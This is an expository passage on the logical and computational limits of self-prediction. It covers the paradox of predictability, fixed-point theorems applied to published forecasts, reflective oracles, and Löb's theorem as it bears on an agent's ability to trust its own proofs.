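The bound applies to a method that must predict every agent in a class, if the class includes an agent that can run the method on its own description and still have time to do the opposite of what it predicts. The class of all programs with a time limit slightly above the predictor's meets this condition. The bound doesn't apply to the class of agents that always output 0, or to a class of agents whose time limits are all well below the predictor's.

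For some time limits, the theorem also gives a particular program that takes only slightly more than T(n) steps, while no method predicts all its outputs within T(n). So there are agents whose decisions, taken as a whole, can't be predicted much faster than by running the agent. This has to be proved for each agent, and it never rules out quick answers on some of the inputs. A predictor can store the right outputs for any finite number of offers in a table and look them up.

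Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, derive a related limit without using a program that does the opposite of what is predicted. Suppose a universal computer could produce every output faster than any computer does, itself included. For any output, there is a fastest program that makes this computer produce it, and the computer would have to produce it faster still, which is impossible. They conclude that every universal predictor is too slow for certain tasks. But the fastest program often just prints the output, so faster prediction is most clearly impossible for an agent that has nothing to work out.

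It is not known whether shortcuts are rare for more ordinary agents. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that human behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that it can be predicted only by simulating it almost completely. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that a universal machine must simulate most other machines step by step to reproduce their outputs. They allow exceptions for machines with an obvious inefficiency, such as C. They could not settle the conjecture or find a fully satisfactory way to state it.

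Krumm and Müller also doubt that speed has much to do with free will, which was Lloyd's real subject. In their example, a computer locked in a safe simulates a cook called John to work out what he will make for breakfast. They argue that John is equally free whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast, so his freedom can't depend on how long the prediction takes. They think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts to get the answer. But Lloyd's argument was meant to explain why people feel free, and for that purpose it may well matter that they can't usually predict their own decisions.

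### Popper's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1950, Karl Popper tried to prove that self-prediction is impossible, and one of his arguments used Gödel's theorem. As Rummens and Cuypers describe it in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), we ask a computer whether it will be able to answer a further question at a later time. That further question is whether the information the computer has at the later time is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the computer can't settle the question about consistency. Popper suggested that it therefore can't settle the first question, about its own future, either.

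Suppose a computer is asked whether its theory is consistent, and it answers only what it can prove. If the theory is sound, the computer will never answer. It can't prove that the theory is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it can't prove that the theory is inconsistent, because that is false. The computer also can't predict by proof that it will never answer. To do so, it would have to prove that some sentence has no proof, and since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, this would also prove that its theory is consistent.

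Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor need not try to answer the Gödelian question. We can build a better one that responds to any mathematical question with an error message. It can then predict that it will print the error message, so Popper's example is no longer an unpredictable event. This is a good answer to the claim that every predictor must fail on the Gödelian question, but it doesn't help a machine that does try to answer such questions.

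Popper's argument has a further problem when the prediction has a deadline. A machine may be unable to determine whether it will ever find a proof, but whether it will find one by noon tomorrow depends on a finite run. If we know what information the machine will have by then, we can work out the answer by ordinary arithmetic, and the only remaining obstacle is the time the calculation takes.

Popper's other two arguments were that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing, and that it can't hold enough information about itself. The self-printing programs in the first section show that a program can reproduce its own text, but a machine's complete physical state could be much harder to capture. Rummens and Cuypers think Popper seems to admit his case isn't fully convincing. They prefer an argument in which the predicted agent learns of the prediction. Takács traces the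 impossibility of self-prediction back to Popper's use of Gödel, and likewise defends a paradox of this kind as a logical refutation of scientific determinism.

### A predictor with more computing power

The arguments so far assume that the agent being predicted can run the predictor. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that these arguments don't rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob, if she has slightly more computing power than he does.

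Suppose Bob must decide within T steps. Alice predicts his decision by simulating his program for T steps, which takes her slightly more than T steps because of bookkeeping. If Bob tries to compute her prediction and do the opposite, he runs out of time. An agent with a longer limit than Alice's could defy her prediction, but predicting that agent would require a predictor with an even longer limit.

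The extra power can be small. Aaronson gives the example of a program that takes n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n². For an input of a thousand symbols, that is about 1,000,691 steps instead of 1,000,000. These figures describe how the times grow with input length and ignore fixed overheads, so a real simulation could easily be several times slower than the original. If Alice wants her answer before Bob acts, she also needs a computer that runs more steps per second than his. Lloyd, too, imagines a computer that simulates a brain fast enough to announce the brain's decision first.

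For this reason, Aaronson sets computational obstacles aside and asks whether physics would let Alice gather enough information about Bob. Quantum mechanics might prevent her from copying the state of his brain accurately enough, which Aaronson regards as an open scientific question. If Bob is an ordinary computer program, she can copy his code.

Alice has to keep her prediction from Bob until he has acted, since he might defy it if he knew. Aaronson suggests that she seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards, or send it to him encrypted and hold back the key. Aaronson thinks that if she were right every time, learning her predictions afterwards would probably change Bob's view of himself as radically as learning them in advance.

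## Predictions that the predicted agent can read

Alice had to keep her prediction in a sealed envelope because Bob might defy it. If she shows it to him before he acts, he can defy it by doing the other thing, which takes almost no computing power, and her extra computing power doesn't help her. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and in the 1960s and 1970s they argued about it mainly as a puzzle about free will. It also matters for self-prediction, because an agent that predicts its own output will often have access to the prediction when it acts.

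### The paradox, premise by premise

In the version by Rummens and Cuypers, a voter will choose 0 or 1 in a referendum, and a predictor must print 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time before the vote. Let P be the number on the slip and D the number the voter chooses.

1. The predictor succeeds only if P = D.
2. The voter learns P before voting.
3. If the voter learns P, then D = not-P.

Premises 2 and 3 give D = not-P. Together with premise 1, this gives P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. If the slip has a 0 on it, the voter chooses 1, and if it has a 1, the voter chooses 0.

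A simple machine can satisfy the third premise, so the premise doesn't require a human being or any special kind of freedom. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes a prediction of which light it will flash and flashes the other one. A program that takes a predicted bit P and outputs 1 − P would also work.

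This program is much simpler than the contrarian agents in the halting argument. Each of those agents contained a copy of the predictor it was built to defeat, so defeating each predictor took a different agent. This program receives the prediction as input and doesn't have to compute it, so the same program can defeat every predictor that must reveal its answer.

### Why more knowledge or speed doesn't help

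Suppose the predictor knows everything about the voter, including that the voter is a contrarian. It can then work out that P = not-P has no solution, but it still has to print something. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that it prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The voter will then choose 1. Everyone who knows the set-up, including the predictor, can foresee this. But the predictor can't make its slip correct by printing 1, because the voter would then choose 0.

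So the predictor can have a correct belief about the vote, as long as it doesn't have to reveal it. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) makes this point in reply to a proposal that every case of the paradox comes from undecidability, the kind of limit that the halting theorem describes. The case with the default answer involves nothing undecidable. The predictor can finish the calculation and store the correct answer, but it can't reveal that answer without making it false.

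Determinism still holds for the same reason. The state of the world before the prediction fixes both P and D, as 0 and 1 in the example, and an observer outside the universe who knew that state and the laws could deduce both. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between this observer and a predictor inside the universe by counting equations. The outside observer has three unknowns (P, D and the observer's own prediction) and three equations, one for each. The predictor inside the universe has only two unknowns, P and D, and the laws already determine both. Requiring that P = D adds a third equation, which may not hold.

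Speed helps the predictor get round this only if it may delay its answer until the voter has no time left to react, when it is hardly predicting any more. Until then, it could repeatedly work out how the voter would respond to its current prediction and secretly change it. If it has to print the slip an hour before the vote, the voter has an hour to read it and decide to vote the other way.

The limits in the previous section came mostly from the time a calculation takes. Here the predictor can have unlimited time before the slip is due, and Rummens and Cuypers allow it infinite computing power.

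### Scriven, MacKay, and Lewis and Richardson

In Michael Scriven's 1965 version, the agent has the same information and predictive abilities as the predictor, so it can calculate the prediction itself, without reading it from a slip of paper, and then do the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour has an essential unpredictability, since the shared information must imply either a false prediction or none. Rummens and Cuypers object that he confuses logical implication with successful prediction. The information can logically imply what the agent will do even if no predictor inside the situation can draw that conclusion and announce it successfully.

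David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966 that his argument depends on how fast the two sides can calculate. Scriven needs both the predictor and the agent to finish. But if each has to complete a simulation of the other before producing its own result, neither will finish, for the same reason that an agent can't wait for a complete simulation of itself. This is a serious problem for Scriven's version, but it doesn't affect the version with the slip, in which the agent has nothing to simulate.

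Donald MacKay, in a series of papers that began in 1960, tried to use the paradox to reconcile free will with a mechanistic brain. He held that a prediction of someone's choice is true only if it would remain correct whether or not the person heard or believed it. By this standard there are no truths about future human choices, and MacKay called such choices "logically indeterminate" until the person makes them. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible because it requires the choice not to depend on earlier events that help to cause it. If the voter never sees the slip and chooses 0, then "the voter will choose 0" was true, even though showing the voter the slip would have made it false.

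The later literature is still divided over how much the paradox has to do with freedom. Rummens and Cuypers deny that being unpredictable is either necessary or sufficient for being free. The red and green box is unpredictable in the relevant sense but not free, and a man who helps his neighbour mend a shed may be acting freely even if everybody expected it. But they think people have what they call take-it-or-leave-it control over predictions they hear. A person might go along with most of them but reject one on learning that the predictor is trying to manipulate her. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) is more sceptical and argues that the paradox has no implications for determinism or for the predictability of deterministic systems.

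### Whether a predictor could know enough

Ismael asks how the paradox can arise in a deterministic world. If the past fixes the future, a being who knew the whole past should be able to predict everything, including what the box will do. She calls such a being a natural oracle if it is part of the universe, and she argues that determinism doesn't make natural oracles possible.

Ismael's argument begins with Newton's physics. A list of past events, however long, doesn't by itself settle what the box will do, because we can always add something that isn't on it, such as a heavy object on its way towards the box. To derive the future, we also need the fact that the list is complete. She holds that no part of the universe has access to that fact, because it could go on collecting particular facts for ever and still not know that there were no more.

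The gap is easier to see in special relativity, where nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second. Suppose the predictor sits next to the box and prints its answer one second before the box acts. A pulse of light 200,000 kilometres away at that moment will arrive in time to affect the box, but the predictor could not yet have received any information about where the pulse was. Any event depends on a wider region of the past than anyone could have known about before it happened.

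Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the predictor could guess the total state instead of knowing it. Suppose it has listed every particular fact about some past moment in a Newtonian universe and hopes that the list is complete. If the guess is right and it calculates correctly, its prediction should be correct, yet the box will still falsify it. Showing that the predictor can't know the total state therefore doesn't explain why it can't succeed by luck. Dorst also doubts that the total state is unknowable under all possible laws. He imagines a small universe made of cells on a grid, like John Conway's Game of Life, with clearly marked edges, and sees no reason an inhabitant couldn't survey all of it.

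Dorst defends a solution that Ismael proposed in *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016) and later gave up, on which laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens. What the predictor prints then helps determine the laws, so the predictor can't have guessed them correctly beforehand. As he admits, this seems to require that the future doesn't exist yet, which is an unusual view to combine with this account of laws and is hard to reconcile with relativity.

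Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think that no such explanation is necessary and that natural oracles may well be possible. They compare the paradox to the sentence "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear this you will not have eggs". That sentence is incoherent, and we don't need any physics to see that.

This has some force even in Dorst's guessing case. The past state of a deterministic universe also determines what the predictor will guess. If some past state led to a predictor that guessed that state, calculated correctly and gave its result to a working box, the laws would make the box flash both colours. So no past state has all those consequences, and nothing in the future has to affect the past to make the guess wrong. Dorst would reply that this only restates the impossibility he wants to explain.

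The second half of Ismael's account matters more for self-prediction, and the guessing objection doesn't apply to it. The box's behavior depends on the prediction, so any calculation of that behavior must include the prediction as an input. The predictor must therefore predict what it will predict, and each time it does, the answer changes. She calls this interference. It is negligible for someone who predicts the tides in New Zealand, but very large for someone who publishes forecasts of elections or share prices.

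### An agent that reads its own forecast

Ismael's *The Open Universe* describes a computer that stores every known fact about the world and displays its answers on a screen. Someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. A different computer could answer the question correctly, and so could the same computer a minute later. Ismael points out that we can't easily dismiss this question as a glitch, because what appears on the screen affects other things. A camera may record it, or somebody may read it and tell a friend, and the computer then can't settle questions about the recording or the conversation either.

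An agent that uses its own forecast to decide what to do is in a similar position. Suppose a programmer gives A, the agent that accepts or refuses offers, an extra step that records a forecast of A's decision before the deciding part runs. If the deciding part can read the forecast, it must respond to the forecast in one of four ways for any given offer.

| Response | Decision after reading "refuse" | Decision after reading "accept" | Correct forecasts |
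|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | Refuse | Refuse | "Refuse" |
| Always accepts | Accept | Accept | "Accept" |
| Complies | Refuse | Accept | Either |
| Defies | Accept | Refuse | Neither |

A correct forecast is a fixed point of the agent's response to forecasts, as in Lawvere's theorem. Agent C in the previous section, which always output 0, belongs in the first row. It could write down its prediction nearly a million steps early because its output didn't depend on the prediction.

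Rummens and Cuypers describe the complying agent as an exceptional case and say that equations of this self-referential kind generally have no solution. The table suggests that this is too pessimistic, since three of the four responses allow a correct forecast. With n possible outputs there are nⁿ responses, of which (n − 1)ⁿ have no fixed point. That is 8 out of 27 for three outputs, or about 30 per cent, and the proportion never rises above about 37 per cent. (Counting responses doesn't tell us how often each kind occurs, and a programmer can always choose to build a contrarian.)

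Even when a fixed point exists, self-prediction succeeds only if the extra step finds it before A decides, and all the limits on time from the previous section still apply.

If A does defy forecasts, the programmer could stop the deciding part from reading them. The forecast can then be correct, but other parts of A could reveal it by acting on it. Suppose another part sees the forecast "accept" and starts to set aside the money. If the deciding part notices that the money has moved, it can work out the forecast and refuse. Rummens makes the same point about outsiders who try to secretly use what they know about someone's future.

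The programmer could instead have A write down its response to each forecast: "if the forecast is 'accept', I will refuse, and if it is 'refuse', I will accept". This statement remains true when A reads it. A contrarian can therefore know how it will respond to every forecast, even though no forecast it reads will be correct.

### Forecasts that stay correct when published

Pollsters have the same problem with voters. In 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, by Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani focused mainly on prices, which producers respond to by changing supply. Simon considered elections, where some voters may switch to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) and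 others may switch away (an underdog effect).

Suppose that if a pollster publishes the forecast that a candidate will get a share x of the vote, she actually gets

f(x) = 0.7 − 0.4x.

In an underdog effect, a candidate's vote share falls as her published forecast rises. Suppose a candidate gets a share of 0.7 − 0.4x when the forecast is x, so she gets 70 per cent if the forecast gives her nothing and 30 per cent if it gives her everything. Suppose also that she would get 60 per cent if nobody published a forecast. If a pollster knows this and publishes 60 per cent, the forecast will be wrong, because the candidate will get 0.7 − 0.24 = 0.46, or 46 per cent. A published forecast of 50 per cent will be correct, because x = 0.5 solves x = 0.7 − 0.4x.

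The correct public forecast therefore differs from the correct private one. To find the public one, the pollster has to know how voters would respond to forecasts other than the one they see. Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, proved that a correct public forecast exists, but not that anyone will have the information needed to find it.

For a single number, this holds because the graph of a continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself must meet the line y = x, as mentioned in the section on Lawvere's theorem. The graph starts on or above that line at x = 0 and ends on or below it at x = 1.

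Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts made of several numbers, such as the shares of three parties. Every continuous function from X to itself has a fixed point if X is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible shares of three parties form a triangle, which meets these conditions. The result can fail if the set isn't convex, as with a circle without its interior, where a quarter turn moves every point.

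Repeated polling sometimes finds the fixed point. If the pollster publishes 60 per cent, learns from a new survey that support has moved to 46 per cent, publishes that, and continues in this way, the results are 0.46, 0.516, 0.4936 and 0.50256, each 0.4 times as far from 0.5 as the one before. But if the response were f(x) = 1 − x, the forecasts would alternate between 0.6 and 0.4 forever, although 0.5 would have been correct from the start. A pollster who knew f could find a fixed point in either case by checking whether f(x) is above or below x at the interval's midpoint, keeping the half where f(x) − x changes sign, and repeating. Twenty rounds would locate it to within about a millionth.

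### When the response jumps

Continuity is a strong assumption about a single agent. The earlier example of an agent with no correct forecast was one that certainly accepts an offer if the forecast probability x of its accepting is below 1/2, and certainly refuses otherwise:

f(x) = 1 if x < 1/2, and f(x) = 0 if x ≥ 1/2.

This kind of response isn't unusual. If a deterministic agent has two possible actions, f can take only the values 0 and 1, so it is either constant or has a jump. If the agent's action depends at all on a probability forecast of that action, f isn't constant and therefore has a jump somewhere.

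Each voter in Simon's example either votes for the candidate or doesn't, so the candidate's share of the vote changes in steps, which are small when there are many voters. With 1,001 voters, the candidate can't get exactly half, but a forecast of 50 per cent could still be within 0.05 percentage points of the result.

A single agent can remove the jump by randomizing its choice. Suppose its probability of accepting stays at 1 until the forecast reaches 0.49, then falls linearly to 0 at a forecast of 0.51. Now 0.5 is a fixed point, but the forecast has to be very precise, because at a forecast of 0.505 the agent accepts with probability 0.25.

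In 1941, Shizuo Kakutani proved a version of Brouwer's theorem that deals with the jump directly. It allows a set F(x) of permitted responses to each x, instead of just one. Let X be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex subset of a finite-dimensional space. Suppose each F(x) is a non-empty convex subset of X, and F has a closed graph, meaning that if points x₁, x₂, … approach x, and permitted responses to them approach y, then y is a permitted response to x. Then some x in X belongs to F(x).

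For the agent with the jump, we let F(x) contain only 1 when x is below 1/2 and only 0 when x is above 1/2. At 1/2, we permit every probability from 0 to 1, which fills in the jump with a vertical line on a graph. The fixed point is 1/2, because 1/2 is one of the permitted responses to the forecast 1/2.

### Reflective oracles, step by step

The vertical line is the main idea behind reflective oracles, which the section on Lawvere's theorem introduced as imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that toss coins. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano wrote *Reflective Oracles* (2015) to describe agents that can reason about one another without treating any of them as a special kind of object outside the rest of the world.

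Each question is whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than some fraction p. M may consult the oracle, but it must, with probability 1, stop and output 0 or 1. The oracle must answer "yes" if M's probability of outputting 1 is above p and "no" if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of "yes". Separate calls are independent, so the same question can get different answers.

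The contrarian program from the earlier example asks an oracle whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The oracle can answer "yes" half the time without contradiction. To see whether any other probability would work, let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer "yes", so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
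- If 1 − q is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer "no", so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, also a contradiction.
- So 1 − q = 1/2. This is the case in which the oracle may answer at random, and it answers "yes" half the time.

The rules therefore force the contrarian to output 1 with probability one half. Another program could estimate this probability by querying the oracle at other thresholds. The oracle always answers "yes" when asked whether the probability is greater than 0.4, and "no" for 0.6. Further queries can narrow the range as much as we like.

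This is weaker than self-prediction, where an agent works out its actual output before acting. The oracle gives the contrarian information about a probability, but the contrarian can't learn from it which digit it is about to output.

To show that the rules are consistent for many programs at once, we first assign each question a probability that the oracle answers "yes". These probabilities determine how often each program outputs 1, which in turn determines the "yes" probabilities that the rules allow for each question: only 1, only 0, or anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the set of questions is finite, and the programs they ask about consult the oracle a limited number of times and only about questions in the set. Then Kakutani's theorem applies to the map from assigned to allowed probabilities, and a fixed point of this map is an oracle that obeys the rules. An extension of the theorem to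 infinitely many dimensions handles all questions together.

Fallenstein and colleagues give another proof of the finite case by building a game from the questions. If there are n questions and no program consults the oracle more than B times, the game has n(2B + 1) players. They obtain the oracle's probabilities from a Nash equilibrium of the game, a choice of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only their own. For the contrarian alone, three players are enough.

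An agent can then use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 earns the agent 20 dollars and action 1 earns it 15, and the agent values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. We write a program E that outputs 1 with probability (value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1)/2, which here is (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle answers "no", so the agent takes action 0. In general, the probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, and the oracle can answer at random only when the two actions are equally good.

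The method also works when the value of an action depends on what a similar agent does. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other perfectly, the loser would always want to switch. With a shared reflective oracle, each player can query the oracle about a program that contains the other player. Suppose the second player chose heads more than half the time. The first would then always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out every combination except both players choosing heads exactly half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every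 Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it.

### What the oracle costs

No program can implement the oracle, even if it can toss coins. Suppose one could. For any question, we could search through sequences of coin tosses until we found one on which the program stopped, and take the answer it gave. When the question is about a deterministic total program and the threshold is 1/2, the rules allow only one answer, so the program's answer would have to be right. We would then have a total program that correctly predicts every total program that outputs 0 or 1, which the previous section proved impossible.

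Being able to solve the halting problem wouldn't remove the original difficulty either. Fallenstein and colleagues note that a machine with this ability can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict other machines that have it.

Later work shows how far beyond ordinary computation one has to go. A learner has a "grain of truth" if its initial beliefs give some positive probability to what the other players will do. This is hard to guarantee when the others are learners of the same kind, because each has to allow for strategies that depend on beliefs about itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. It proves that for a broad range of initial beliefs about such environments, a program with the oracle can also compute the best policy. The agent can therefore reason about itself and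 about other agents as powerful as itself.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues say that the 2016 paper didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to the original problem, posed by two economists in 1993, and they give a corrected solution. They also construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own policy and uses predictions of its own behaviour instead of planning.

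All their results are limit-computable, which is weaker than being able to calculate a number to any accuracy we ask for. An agent with a deadline could stop the approximating program early and use its latest guess, but the theorem doesn't tell it how far wrong that guess might be. (Logical induction, which a later section describes, is a computable alternative with guarantees that hold only in the long run.)

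### When several forecasts would be correct

A response can also have more than one fixed point. Suppose that, because of a bandwagon effect, a candidate who is forecast to win a share x of the vote actually wins f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 would all be correct. A pollster might know this function perfectly and still have no evidence about which of the three to publish, because the result depends on which one she chooses. The fixed point at 1/2 is unstable. If she publishes 0.6, the candidate gets about 0.65, and if she then publishes that figure, the candidate gets about 0.72. With repeated polls, the candidate's share would approach 1.

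Reflective oracles have the same freedom. If two agents want to choose the same side of the road, one oracle can make them both choose left and another can make them both choose right, and both oracles answer every question correctly. The agents coordinate because they share an oracle, but their preferences alone don't determine which one.

In the extreme case the response copies the forecast, so any forecast is correct. Ismael gives the example of a computer that has to answer the question "what is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Since any answer would be correct, the computer is free to choose one for its effects on other things. She suggests that a decision is much like this. A person who asks herself what she will decide can't be mistaken if she decides by answering.

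The philosopher David Velleman had argued along these lines in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989). He regards an intention as a kind of prediction that makes itself true. Someone choosing between walking home and taking the bus would be right whether she said "I'll walk" or "I'll take the bus", so her evidence about herself doesn't oblige her to say one and not the other. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. He thinks people mistake it for a gap in the causes of their actions, although it would exist even if those causes had already settled what they were going to say.

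Other people don't share this freedom. If she has walked home on 990 of the last 1,000 evenings, a friend who wants to make an accurate prediction should expect her to walk. She can set the same record aside without risking an error, but only if what she says will in fact control what she does. That is a question about which she needs evidence. Ismael observes that a decision to raise one's hand in a second's time is nearly always effective, a decision about when to get up tomorrow is less reliable, and a decision about the sunrise has no effect at all. Someone who has often resolved to get up at five and has stayed in bed can't make "I'll get up at five" true just by saying it, and her past mornings are then evidence that she shouldn't ignore. (Whether she can sensibly assign probabilities to her options while she is still deciding is a separate dispute, which comes up in a later section.)

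Ismael thinks that this freedom and the ability to defy any prediction one hears give a much better explanation of why people feel free than Lloyd's argument about how much computation it takes to simulate a decision. If a person could simulate her decision with little computation and learn the result in advance, she would have one more piece of information to consider, and she could still do the opposite.

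## Why a consistent reasoner cannot prove its own soundness

More time can help an agent predict its own output, but it doesn't help the agent certify itself. If A's axioms are consistent, A will never find a proof that everything it can prove is true, however long it searches. This follows from Löb's theorem, which builds on two of Gödel's theorems.

### Gödel's two theorems

Let T be the theory in which an agent reasons. Gödel's theorems make three assumptions about it.

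- T has a computable list of axioms, so a program can check whether something is a proof in T.
- T contains enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic is enough for the first theorem. It has seven axioms for counting, adding and multiplying, but no induction, so it can prove that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 but not that x + y = y + x for all x and y. The usual proofs of the second theorem need somewhat more, and Peano arithmetic (PA) has plenty.
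- T is consistent.

The first incompleteness theorem is that there is a sentence in T's language that T neither proves nor refutes. The second is that T can't prove its own consistency. The formula for consistency is ¬□⊥, which means that T does not prove ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

All three assumptions are necessary. If we took every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, T would settle every question of arithmetic, but no program could tell which sentences were axioms. A theory without enough arithmetic can also be complete, meaning that it settles every question in its own language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the examples of Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of the real numbers, both of which Tarski proved complete. Neither theory can define the whole numbers, so neither can code proofs in the usual way, and an agent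 that reasoned only about geometry couldn't ask whether it was consistent. An inconsistent theory leaves no question unsettled because it proves every sentence.

The first theorem uses the sentence G from earlier sections, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would also prove □G, because the proof can be checked within T. But it would also prove ¬□G, by the equivalence, so a consistent T doesn't prove G. It might still refute G. Rosser avoided this problem in 1936 by replacing "has a proof" with "has a proof, and its negation has no proof with a smaller code number". The diagonal lemma then gives a different sentence, which no consistent T can prove or refute.

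Although T cannot prove G, a stronger theory can. If we add G to T as an axiom, the new theory proves G in one line, but it also has its own version of G.

### Three conditions on provability

Gödel argued for the second theorem by observing that the proof of the first can be carried out within T. T can prove "if T is consistent, then G has no proof", so if T could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G. This argument requires T to prove statements about its own proofs, and three facts, called the derivability conditions, are enough for it to work.

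| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T proves φ, then T proves □φ | When T has a proof, it can prove that it has one |
| D2 | T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ) | T can prove that it combines its theorems by "if … then" |
| D3 | T proves □φ → □□φ | T can prove that D1 holds for φ |

D1 holds because checking a proof is a calculation that T can carry out. For D2, we join a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and add χ as the last line, which gives a proof of χ. D3 takes far more work because we have to carry out the argument for D1 inside T. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts this at about a dozen pages of tedious detail. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof of the second theorem in 1939, using a clumsier set of conditions that Löb later simplified.

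D1 applies only when T proves φ. It doesn't let T prove φ → □φ, which would mean that every truth has a proof. If T could prove G → □G, it would refute G, because it already proves G → ¬□G.

The second theorem also depends on how we express provability. Rosser's version counts a proof only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code. T has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, with some code k, so a proof of 0 = 1 would count only if its code were no larger than k. If T is consistent, no such proof exists, and T can prove this by checking every number up to k. T therefore proves its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. This is no use as a certificate, because it rules out only proofs of 0 = 1 with codes up to k. By the second theorem, Rosser's formula must fail at least one of the three conditions.

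### Löb's theorem and its proof

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether T proves the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence H that is true if and only if it has a proof. The diagonal lemma gives such a sentence, for which T proves H ↔ □H. Georg Kreisel showed the next year that the answer depends on how we express provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, settled the question for the standard way of expressing it. His first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence. An anonymous referee, who was Henkin himself according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested the general result.

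If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

To prove this, suppose T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). T then proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
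7. □φ → φ, our assumption.
8. □ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by D1.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any φ and show that if ψ has a proof, so does φ. Combining this with the assumption that φ holds if it has a proof gives line 8. Line 8 is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and φ follows.

Löb's paper applies the same reasoning to ordinary language, again at the referee's suggestion. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. But that conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A can be any sentence, this seems to prove that every sentence is true. This is a version of Curry's paradox. Provability avoids the paradox because line 7 can't simply be assumed in T. Hardly anyone would question the corresponding line for truth,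 "if φ is true, then φ".

Henkin's question now has an answer. T proves □H → H, because H and □H are equivalent, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking φ to be ⊥. The formula ¬□⊥ expresses T's consistency, and it is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥ because a statement is false exactly when it implies a contradiction. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So only an inconsistent T can prove its own consistency.

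Conversely, the second incompleteness theorem implies Löb's theorem. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ but not φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent, since otherwise T would prove φ. T also proves ¬φ → ¬□φ, so T + ¬φ proves that T doesn't prove φ. T + ¬φ therefore proves its own consistency, which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem.

### What the agent can't prove

For each sentence φ, the agent's reflection principle includes the claim that if the agent can prove φ, then φ is true. These claims must be stated separately because Tarski's theorem rules out the truth predicate the agent would need to state them all at once. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove the claim for φ only if it can prove φ.

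Suppose A is considering an offer and hasn't yet found a proof that the offer is profitable. It would be useful to know beforehand that such a proof could be trusted: "if I can prove that this offer is profitable, then it is." But A can prove this only if it can also prove that the offer is profitable. Once it has done that, the assurance adds nothing, since "if anything whatever, then the offer is profitable" now follows by simple logic. (These claims concern proofs of any length. Limiting the length changes the result, as a later section explains.)

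The claims about sentences that A can refute are just as hard to prove. A can prove that 7 isn't even, so for A, "if I can prove that 7 is even, then 7 is even" is equivalent to "I can't prove that 7 is even". If A proved that, it would amount to proving its own consistency, as it did for Popper's computer.

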